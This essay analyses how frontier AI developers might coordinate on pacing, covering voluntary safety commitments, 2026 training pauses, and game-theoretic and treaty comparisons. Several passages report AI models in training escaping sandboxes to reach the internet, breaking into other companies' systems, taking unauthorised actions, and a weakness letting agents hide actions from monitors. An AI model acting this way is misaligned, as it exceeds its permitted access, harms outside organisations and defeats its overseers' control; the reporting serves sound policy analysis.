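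OpenAI published guidelines on what the documentation should cover. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, groups them under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested. They should also use partly trained versions of the model to search for holes in the sandbox, store records of its actions where nobody can alter them, and run a live monitor that alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

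Many of these items are easy to check. An inspector can see whether the records are tamper-proof without deciding whether the model is safe. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the model inside the company or by customers. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's own staff conduct these reviews, so its rivals could not rely on them unless outsiders saw the evidence and had a say in the decision.

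### What makes a principle checkable

A principle becomes checkable when the parties attach four details to it: a named decision, a named judge, a written reason and a date.

The decision should be a specific act that leaves a record. Giving a new model access to the computers on which engineers build its successor is such an act, and the access logs would record it. "Develop AI responsibly" doesn't describe a specific act. The judge should be a particular person or organisation that the parties choose before a dispute arises. Otherwise, a company that receives an unfavourable finding could look for a more sympathetic evaluator.

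The written reason should state what the judge tested, what the evidence showed and how uncertain the judge was. A second evaluator can use it to find mistakes, though it cannot guarantee a correct decision. It also makes favouritism easier to see, since a judge who approved Birch's model would have to explain why the same evidence was not enough for Cedar's.

The date shows whether the approval came before the act. The evaluator also has to decide by that date, and the parties need to agree on what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the evaluator has 30 days to examine Alder's safety case. If a missed deadline counts as approval, Alder gains by submitting thousands of pages that nobody can read in time. If it counts as refusal, a slow or understaffed evaluator can hold up the company indefinitely, even if its safety case is sound.

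## How developers have kept their voluntary commitments

An agreement among Alder, Birch and Cedar would achieve little if companies like them usually broke their promises. Frontier developers have made safety promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have checked some of them. None of those promises limited the pace of development, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training and held back models, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

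### The 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and research into social risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to check whether the companies had kept them. A company scored a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

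The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Some promises fared much better than others:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
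| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every risk that the commitment lists | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models can do, which also helps promote them. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters. Anyone who steals them has the finished model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none of the other five earned more than two of the three points, so the average could not exceed 21%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is consistent with these scores.

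A low score for security doesn't prove that a company has poor security, because the company may be withholding details that could help a thief. Companies have less reason for secrecy in the next weakest area, rewards for outsiders who report faults, where the average was 34%, because a reward attracts nobody unless the company advertises it.

The scores measure disclosure, so they may be too low for a company that kept a promise without publishing evidence. They can also be too high. Companies that make no audio or images automatically received full marks for watermarking them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation.

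Wang and colleagues also did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed anything.

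### Frameworks after the Seoul summit

It is easier to check whether a company has published a frontier safety framework, as 20 companies eventually promised to do under the Seoul commitments. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, including those of all the leading American developers, but eight signatories had not published one. The first framework dates from September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the promise cannot have caused it.

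Some frameworks also covered only part of the Seoul promise to stop developing or deploying a model that is too risky. In METR's comparison, Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, and Cohere had conditions for neither. Under xAI's framework at the time, the company could have kept training a model it considered too dangerous to deploy.

### Promises that depend on rivals

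Some promises to stop or maintain safeguards weaken if rivals do not do the same. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

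The reasoning is that if Cedar releases a model that helps novices make weapons, strict safeguards on Alder's model prevent few attacks, because attackers will use Cedar's. But suppose Alder and Birch block 95% of harmful requests and Cedar blocks 60%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Alder and Birch could both drop to 65%, so the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all three. The condition about overall risk should prevent this when the stricter safeguards would still reduce risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met.

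In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a policy that included a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that under the new policy the company will hold back dangerous AI only while it thinks it has a "significant lead".

In his November essay, Amodei gave his reasons for staying near the front of AI development. He argues that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The leader has the most influence, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop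 if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley makes a related argument with numbers. If AI turns out well with a probability of 80% when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% when a rival does, Anthropic should not stop alone. This assumes that the rivals would carry on regardless. Suppose instead that they would also slow down with probability *q*, and that the chance of a good outcome would be 95% if they did. Stopping then leads to a good outcome with probability 0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*). This is more than 0.80 when *q* is above 57%, so the decision depends, as in the stag hunt, on how likely the others are to follow.

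Atlas Daily complains that under Anthropic's new policy, "if rivals catch up, all bets are off". Amodei himself writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the pledge might not apply most of the time, depending on how large a lead Anthropic considers "significant". It also wouldn't apply when the race is closest and the temptation to cut precautions is strongest.

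OpenAI's clause depends on how well a rival protects its models, and Anthropic's depends on who is ahead, so neither commits the company to pace if others pace. If Alder had Anthropic's clause and was level with Birch, it could continue with a dangerous model even while Birch was pausing.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pause of the summer affected a single model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access to it and used the failures to design better tests.

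The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company says these measures "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards.

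Some of that burden is permanent. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed for the model use it covers, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environment and found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train frontier models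 without internet access until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI kept selling its existing models during this pause. It also released a new one, GPT-6 Sol, on 22 September, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a site that republishes articles from elsewhere.

Outsiders know the length of the pause only from OpenAI, which announced the resumption three weeks after it happened. Earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed the company's internal systems in a pilot and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier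 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In mid-November OpenAI was still citing this as an example of how it was pacing its work. This is the easiest of OpenAI's steps to verify, because anyone can check that a model is not on sale. But an unreleased model can still help its developer's researchers, and the chips that would have served customers are free for other uses. Holding back a release therefore protects the public from misuse of that model but may not slow the race.

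### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei has claimed Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by withholding its Mythos models.

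Anthropic's summer pause resembled OpenAI's. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. Anthropic moved some teams to security work, and each had to meet set criteria before returning to its former role, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). The pause therefore depended on results as well as time, although Anthropic wrote the criteria and judged whether the teams had met them.

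The pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November was different because, he said, no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would extend the delay if necessary. Existing models stayed on sale. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to areas such as alignment. According to Freedom Bunker, only dozens had moved by the end of November, and the larger group was still to follow.

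Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it may not change who wins. If Anthropic finished six weeks later, its chance of beating two otherwise level rivals would fall from 33% to 31% under Gan's formula. That may overstate the effect, since smaller-scale research continued. The result also depends heavily on Gan's uncertain estimate of how much speed matters.

Outsiders also struggle to tell a delay from a normal schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody inside the company would expose a false claim this public. Anthropic's prospectus is still the better evidence. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic used it in late October to tell investors that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month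 to protect its weights from theft. The disclosure makes it harder to believe that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay. The stated reason also suggests a commercial motive, because the weights are among the company's most valuable assets.

### Whether rivals followed

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, but there is little sign that either was responding to the other. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic published a risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Both companies had just learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave each a reason to pause regardless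 of what the other did. Each revealed its pause only after it had begun, so a rival had little or no chance to match it in time.

When OpenAI paused training in September, its competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause and two stronger models on 9 November, one of them available only to vetted organisations. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google had its own reasons for caution because, as KTVU reports, it had disclosed in September that a Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May.

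These releases are weaker evidence of racing than they look. Companies train models months before releasing them, so a launch in October is little evidence of how a company reacted to a pause in September. Google could have slowed its next training run without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic's Dianne Penn also told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker. Still, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that the Washington Post questioned how the companies' calls for a slowdown would affect their actions, given the continuing releases.

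OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In a stag hunt, where restraint is the best choice only if others also show it, a company without that knowledge cannot tell whether to restrain itself, even if its rivals have already done so.

### Three explanations for compliance

A company may keep a voluntary commitment because doing so is easy, because it would have done the same anyway, or because its rivals did their part too. A shared rule on the pace of AI development would be burdensome and would ask companies to do what they would not do alone, so only a record of companies keeping commitments because their rivals did would give much reason to expect them to follow it without penalties.

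The White House scores fit the first explanation fairly well. Every company kept its promise to report capabilities, and such reporting helps win customers, while few showed evidence of expensive work such as detecting insider threats. But rewards for reporting faults are cheap for a large company, and half of the 16 companies scored zero on them. Vague wording and neglect probably account for some of the failures.

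Idle chips and late models are expensive even when they barely change the odds of winning, so low cost does not explain the training pauses if the companies' accounts are accurate. The second explanation fits the summer pauses and OpenAI's September pause better. A developer whose models are attacking other companies' computers faces lawsuits, lost customers and the risk of another attack, and would have reason to stop even if it had no rivals and had made no promises. The record is not enough to determine how much the companies' own frameworks added to these motives. OpenAI's early evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity contributed to the August pause, so OpenAI's framework may have made that pause longer or broader.

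The evidence for reciprocity is the weakest. Safety frameworks spread from one company in 2023 to twelve in 2025, which is consistent with Amodei's Race to the Top, but governments were asking for frameworks over the same period. His account of how job candidates influence rival companies is plausible, though he heads the company that benefits from it. It also concerns practices that a company can copy without falling behind, which do not include slower training.

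Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test than the earlier pauses because no incident prompted it and the company announced it well before it was due to end. OpenAI's statement that day asked for shared standards but did not include a matching delay. If a rival postpones a training run before January, no incident explains the delay, and outsiders can confirm the original date, the delay will be the first clear case of one frontier developer slowing down because another did.

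## Numbers and monitored norms compared

A developer willing to match its rivals' restraint first has to find out whether they are showing any. Its evidence will be imperfect under any agreement, because company records can be misleading and evaluators make mistakes. Economists have long studied how cooperation can be sustained when evidence is imperfect, mostly in cartels and employment contracts. Their results help show when a numeric target works better than a monitored norm.

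### Cooperation on unreliable evidence

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar agree to pace and check on each other every quarter, with the same payoffs as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 once, but if the agreement breaks down, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later quarter.

The companies see only a signal of whether anyone has cheated, such as an auditor's report, which is either good or bad. A bad signal appears with probability *p* if everyone complies and *q* if one company cheats, and it permanently ends the agreement. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next quarter.

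Let *W* be the value of the agreement to Alder, compared with a breakdown. Alder gets 2 more this quarter, and the agreement survives into the next quarter with probability 1 − *p*:

*W* = 2 + δ(1 − *p*)*W*, so *W* = 2 / (1 − δ(1 − *p*))

If Alder cheats for a quarter, it gains 1 but raises the probability of a breakdown from *p* to *q*. Its expected loss is δ(*q* − *p*)*W*, so complying pays when:

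2δ(*q* − *p*) / (1 − δ(1 − *p*)) ≥ 1

With δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.6, the left side is 4.7. Alder would lose almost five times what it gained by cheating, so it complies. If *q* is only 0.15, the left side is 0.47 and Alder does better by cheating. Alder complies only if *q* is above about 0.21, which means cheating must make a bad signal roughly twice as likely.

The formula has no term for how precisely the lawyers word the rule. Wording matters only through its effect on *p* and *q*, as these invented but plausible probabilities illustrate:

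| Rule | *p* | *q* | Expected loss from cheating, per 1 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90 days between public releases | 0.01 | 0.95 | 15.5 |
| At least 20% of compute for safety research, judged from the company's own labels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Evaluator's approval before a model works on its successor, with good access for the evaluator | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4.7 |
| The same approval, from an evaluator who sees little | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

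A numeric target that anyone can check is the strongest deterrent. But a precise target for a poorly measured quantity can deter less than a vague norm whose evaluator can see clearly what developers do. The norm fails if the evaluator has to guess.

### Breakdowns without a culprit

Even when nobody cheats, a false alarm rate of 10% ends the agreement after ten quarters on average. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why companies may have to accept such breakdowns. In their model, the members of a cartel agree to restrict production to keep the price high, but they can see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls if a member overproduces, but also if demand is weak. The members therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce as much as they would without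 a cartel. After a fixed time, they restrict production again.

If the trigger for a price war is well chosen, no member ever cheats. Everyone then knows that a low price came from weak demand, but they fight the price war anyway, because a member that expected forgiveness would overproduce. By the same logic, a pacing agreement could break down after a bad audit even if no one had cheated.

Limiting the length of the price war makes cooperation more valuable. If a bad signal suspends the pacing agreement instead of ending it, the companies can choose the shortest suspension that still deters cheating. With *p* = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the results are:

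| *q* | Shortest suspension that deters cheating | Value of the agreement, *W* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 quarters | 17.1 |
| 0.25 | 8 quarters | 13.2 |
| 0.15 | None is long enough | – |

The agreement would be worth 20 with perfect evidence, but it is worth 10.5 if every bad signal ends it permanently. A better observer therefore helps honest companies too, because they can be more lenient after a false alarm.

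Green and Porter add that a cartel may do best by giving up some profit in normal times so that price wars are rarer or shorter. Developers might similarly prefer a modest slowdown they can sustain over an ideal one that keeps breaking down.

The comparison with a cartel has limits. Green and Porter assume a stable industry, whereas frontier AI changes quickly. They also assume that members cannot punish one suspect separately, so everyone suffers in a price war. That would be a bad way to enforce pacing, because the punishment would be the very race that the agreement exists to prevent, and it would put people outside the companies at risk. Unlike a rise in the industry's best benchmark score, an evaluator's finding can identify the company at fault, which makes it possible to fine that company while the others continue to pace.

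Their condition that all members must see the same signal does apply here, because otherwise members cannot tell whether they are supposed to be cooperating. If an evaluator reported Birch's breach only to Alder, Cedar would see Alder start racing for no apparent reason and might conclude that Alder was the one cheating.

### Evidence that arrives late

Even reliable evidence of cheating can come too late to stop a company from benefiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms under a shared risk of disaster, each firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time, *L*, until it deploys the model. Full speed is 1, and safety knowledge advances at a slower speed, *g*. A firm that abandons pacing and races until its rival finds out gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If models stay hidden for six months and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, the lead is three months of full-speed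 progress, which could decide who is ahead among companies that are only a few months apart.

The delay matters most at intermediate levels of danger, where each firm paces only because its rival would otherwise start racing. If the delay is too long, this threat fails because a firm gains more from its lead than it loses in the race that follows. If the danger is high enough, pacing can continue however long the delay, because neither firm wants its capabilities to outpace safety, even when its rival can't see them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or eliminate the delay by tracking models before deployment.

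*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, is less reassuring about high danger. In its model, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, but because the firms observe each other imperfectly, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. A firm that stops can never restart, so stopping first is riskier than pacing. This favours agreements that let a developer resume quickly if its rivals do not follow.

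These results mean that an early, rough judgement can be more useful than an exact figure published later. If a perfect count of Alder's training compute were released with the finished model, Birch would learn how far Alder had gone only after training had ended.

### Deciding before or after the fact

Which form is better also depends on how often a question comes up and how soon its answer changes. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, with standards, whose content a judge settles afterwards. "Drive at no more than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Rules usually take more effort to create because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use because people must predict what a judge will decide, and the judge must then work out the answer for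 each case.

A rule is therefore worth the effort if it settles enough cases before it goes out of date. Suppose experts need 60 units of work to set a sensible compute limit and 1 unit to apply it to a model, while an evaluator who judges each model from scratch needs 10. The limit saves 9 units per model, so it takes seven models to recover the initial work. If three developers each train two frontier models a year, they will reach the seventh in 14 months. By then, if algorithms improve threefold a year, a run at the limit achieves more than three times what it did when the experts set the limit.

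Rules suit road traffic because millions of drivers face the same question every day and the answer hardly changes. Frontier AI is better suited to standards because it has few developers, few large decisions and fast-changing technology. The case for rules would be stronger if an agreement covered hundreds of smaller companies, or if the number did not depend on the state of the technology. For example, a requirement to report a serious incident within three days would remain usable for years.

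Kaplow also argues that rules can influence behaviour more than standards, because people can more easily find out what rules require. The monitored norm for Alder, Birch and Cedar partly avoids this weakness of standards, since the evaluator decides before the new model starts work on its successor. Alder will know by then whether it is allowed to go ahead, but while it is still paying to train the model, it has to guess whether the evaluator will approve it.

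A number isn't necessarily simpler than a norm. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers or judges supply its content. A compute limit that deals with abandoned runs, synthetic data and distillation could fill many pages, and developers would need experts to interpret it.

### Work that nobody measures

Numeric targets can also draw effort away from work that no one can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate this with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills well but curiosity and creative thinking badly. If teachers have limited time, a bonus for scores can lead them to teach more of what is on the test and less of everything else. Some may cheat, like a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test.

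In the model, an employer chooses how strongly to reward a measurable task that competes for a worker's attention with an unmeasurable one. In simplified form, the best reward is proportional to:

*B*₁ − *dB*₂

*B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work is lost for each extra unit of measured work. Noise in the measurement reduces the reward further.

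Suppose Alder's safety team divides its time between running experiments, which use compute and count towards a quota, and studying the results, which uses almost none. An extra unit of experiments is worth 3 and an extra unit of study is worth 8. If each extra unit of experiments displaces a tenth of a unit of study, the net value is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so a quota is useful. If it displaces half a unit, the net value is 3 − 4 = −1, and a quota does more harm than good. This happened to Cedar in the first section, when it met its 20% target with projects of little value.

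A measured task can also help with unmeasured ones. If keeping tamper-proof records of a model's actions makes it easier to study the model, *d* is negative, and requiring the records encourages that study too. An agreement can safely set firm numeric requirements for tasks like this.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same effort, the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. But they assume that people will do some useful work without a bonus. That is plausible for teachers, and probably for many safety researchers. It is less certain for a company racing its competitors, which could do less safety work of every kind if a safety quota were removed. Critics of numeric targets therefore have to explain what would motivate developers instead.

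One answer is to restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer should limit outside business most strictly for employees whose main work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission already has an incentive to concentrate on selling, but an official on a fixed salary lacks that incentive. Similarly, a rule that keeps a new model out of capability research leaves less capability work for researchers and chips to do. The company then gives up less by assigning them to safety work, and nobody has to measure the quality of that work.

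They also recommend giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. In an AI agreement, an auditor could check numeric requirements for security and record-keeping while an evaluator judged how well the developer understood its model. This would keep the evaluator from focusing on whatever was easiest to count.

This theory describes an employer and a worker, and no frontier developer employs the others. Penalties under an agreement would still direct a company's effort much as a bonus directs a worker's, but the companies would have to agree on the penalties or leave them to a government.

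### Matching the form to the variable

Taken together, these results favour a number when outsiders can observe the quantity quickly, the right value changes slowly, and companies cannot easily replace good work with work that merely counts. They favour a norm when the opposite is true and the parties trust the judge. The main proposals for AI developers compare as follows:

| Variable | How well outsiders can observe it | How long a value stays right | Where effort may shift | Better form |
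|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days between public releases | Very well | Long | Internal use of unreleased models | Number |
| Training compute | Fairly well with access to chip records | Perhaps a year | Better algorithms, longer reasoning | Number that triggers a review |
| Safety share of compute | Poorly, since it depends on labels | Moderately long | Low-value projects that count | Number that triggers a review |
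| Whether the developer understands its model | Only with deep access | No value to set | Persuading the evaluator | Norm, with a trusted judge |

A release interval is the easiest of these rules to enforce, but it only partly addresses the danger that most worries developers, because a company could use an unreleased model to build its successor. A rule based on how well a developer understands its model would address the danger more directly, but that understanding is much harder to observe. Developers therefore often have to choose between a rule they can enforce well and one that targets the danger.

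### Favouritism and endless argument

The strongest argument against norms is that they give discretion to a judge, who might favour one company over another. A developer also knows its costs better than any judge, so it can exaggerate the expense of a safeguard to get a lighter one. And a company that dislikes a finding can dispute it for as long as the procedure allows.

In the repeated game, favouritism could destroy an agreement in two ways. Suppose the judge is biased against Alder and raises false alarms about it 30% of the time instead of 10%. With *q* still at 0.6, Alder's expected loss from cheating is 1.5 times its gain, so it would still comply. But the agreement is worth 5.4 to Alder instead of 10.5, so it might refuse to join. If the same judge overlooks most of Birch's breaches, so that *q* is 0.15 for Birch, Birch will cheat, and the others will soon have no reason to comply.

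Long disputes weaken deterrence even if the judge is honest and always right. If Alder can keep cheating while it contests a finding, it gains 1 in every quarter of the dispute and loses 2 in every quarter afterwards. With δ = 0.9, Alder gains overall from cheating if it can make the dispute last at least 11 quarters. In the scenario on which Gan bases his model, developers racing at full speed finish in six quarters. The parties can prevent this kind of cheating by requiring the disputed work to stop until the appeal is over, so that delay hurts the developer.

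Numeric targets reduce these problems only when companies cannot argue about how to count. A judge who decides which projects count as safety research can favour Birch about as easily as one who decides whether Birch understands its model, although the favour may be smaller.

### Numbers that trigger a review

Companies can use both an imperfect number and an imperfect judge. *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), sets out the informativeness principle, under which a contract should use any information that reveals something about a person's choices and ignore the rest. Even a poor measure of compute can therefore be useful, as long as the penalty does not depend on it alone.

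Suppose the agreement flags a company when its recorded research share exceeds a limit. Because the records are unreliable, this happens in 30% of quarters when the company complies and 70% when it cheats. If a flag leads only to a review, and the agreement breaks down only if the evaluator also finds a breach, the two probabilities multiply. With the evaluator from the earlier example, who wrongly finds a breach 10% of the time and correctly finds one 60% of the time, *p* falls to 0.03 and *q* is 0.42:

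| Design | *p* | *q* | Expected loss from cheating, per 1 gained | Average time until a false alarm ends the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.9 | 3 quarters |
| Evaluator alone, every quarter | 0.10 | 0.60 | 4.7 | 10 quarters |
| Number, then evaluator | 0.03 | 0.42 | 5.5 | 33 quarters |

The combination deters cheating more strongly than either part alone and produces far fewer false alarms. The evaluator must review an honest company in only 30% of quarters. These figures assume the two checks make mistakes independently. If the evaluator relies on the same misleading records, the second check adds little.

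A developer that knows the limit may also arrange its records to stay just below it. The flag would then never appear, so nobody would review the company and it could cheat safely. Random reviews are a simple remedy. If the evaluator ignored the number and reviewed a randomly chosen 30% of quarters, *p* would be 0.03 and *q* would be 0.18, and the expected loss from cheating would still be 2.1 times the gain. An agreement could combine the numeric trigger with random reviews to catch companies that avoid the trigger.

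Numbers can also limit an evaluator's discretion. Suppose a law turned Amodei's 60 to 90 days into a minimum wait of 60 days, which an evaluator could extend to no more than 90. A careless or captured evaluator could not approve a model on the first day, and a hostile one could add only 30 days. By the earlier calculation, a developer would lose 5 days of progress from those 30 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and 15 days if it doubles the speed. A company can more easily accept an evaluator it does not fully trust when it knows the most it could lose from an unfair decision.

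The same cap would bind an honest evaluator who still had serious doubts on day 90. The agreement would need a separate power to hold back a dangerous model for longer. The parties could require stronger evidence, or a second evaluator's consent, before anyone used that power.

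## What other industries and treaties show

Governments and companies in other fields have also had to choose between numeric targets and monitored norms. Four cases are well documented: the G20's dispute over trade imbalances, the two main climate treaties, a chemical industry safety programme, and the body that inspects American nuclear plants.

### The G20's 4% cap

In October 2010, finance ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, met in Gyeongju, South Korea, to discuss trade imbalances. A country's current account is its balance from trade, investment income and transfers of money. One country's surplus is matched by deficits elsewhere, so governments cannot reduce imbalances separately. *US stifled at G20 meet* (Flynn and Egan, 2010) reported that Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury Secretary, asked every member to keep its current account imbalance below a specified share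 of national output. US officials wanted a limit of 4% by 2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 meeting ends with U.S. failing to secure key support* (2010).

The Christian Science Monitor's *Geithner keeps pressure on China after G20 finance meeting* put the United States' deficit at 3.2%, so the country already met its own limit. China and Russia each had a surplus of 4.7%, and Germany had one of 6.1%. Britain, Australia, Canada and France, which all ran trade deficits, backed the proposal. China, Germany, Russia, Japan and India rejected it, AJOT reported. Self-interest explains most of these positions, but not India's, since it also ran a deficit. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) raised another objection, that targets would distract governments from the real problem of how to increase domestic demand sustainably.

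At a summit in Seoul the next month, leaders instead adopted "indicative guidelines", which would consist of "a range of indicators" (communiqué quoted in China Daily, 2010). If a country's imbalance was persistently large, the G20 would examine the causes and take national circumstances into account. In 2011 ministers chose the indicators, including public debt, private saving and the external balance, and used them to select seven members for closer study: China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) assessed each one under the G20's Mutual Assessment Process, in which members review one another's economic plans. The G20 had therefore adopted numbers that trigger a review but no penalty.

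China's surplus fell to about 2% of output in 2011, while Germany's rose above 8% by 2015, twice the proposed cap. We can't learn much about the guidelines from either change, because China's surplus had been shrinking since 2007, mostly for other reasons, and nobody knows whether Germany would have obeyed a cap. Under a firmer European Union rule, in place since 2011, a surplus above 6%, averaged over three years, is a warning sign that can lead to an in-depth review. Germany exceeded that figure for years, and the European Commission reviewed it repeatedly but never fined it.

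AI developers would face the same difficulty in choosing a number, because any figure immediately shows who has to change. If Birch gives 25% of its compute to safety research and Alder gives 18%, Birch can propose a 20% minimum without changing its own share, while Alder would have to give more. Under a monitored norm, developers don't learn who has to change until the first finding, which makes the norm easier to sign.

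A numeric target suits AI developers better than it suited the G20 in one respect, because a developer decides directly how to use its chips, while a government can only influence its current account, which results from the decisions of millions of households and companies. But the IMF could draw on national statistics that already followed common definitions, and nobody has equivalent figures for compute.

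### Kyoto's targets and Paris's pledges

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries. On average, they had to emit about 5% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. Each country counted its emissions by common methods, and international expert teams reviewed the count. Countries could buy allowances from others that had emitted less than their limit. A country that still exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, so an overshoot of 10 million tonnes would reduce its future allowances by 13 million tonnes.

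That penalty affects only countries that accept a limit for the next period. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing. Japan and Russia remained members but refused new targets, and the United States had never ratified the treaty. The amendment that set limits for 2013–2020 entered into force on the last day of 2020.

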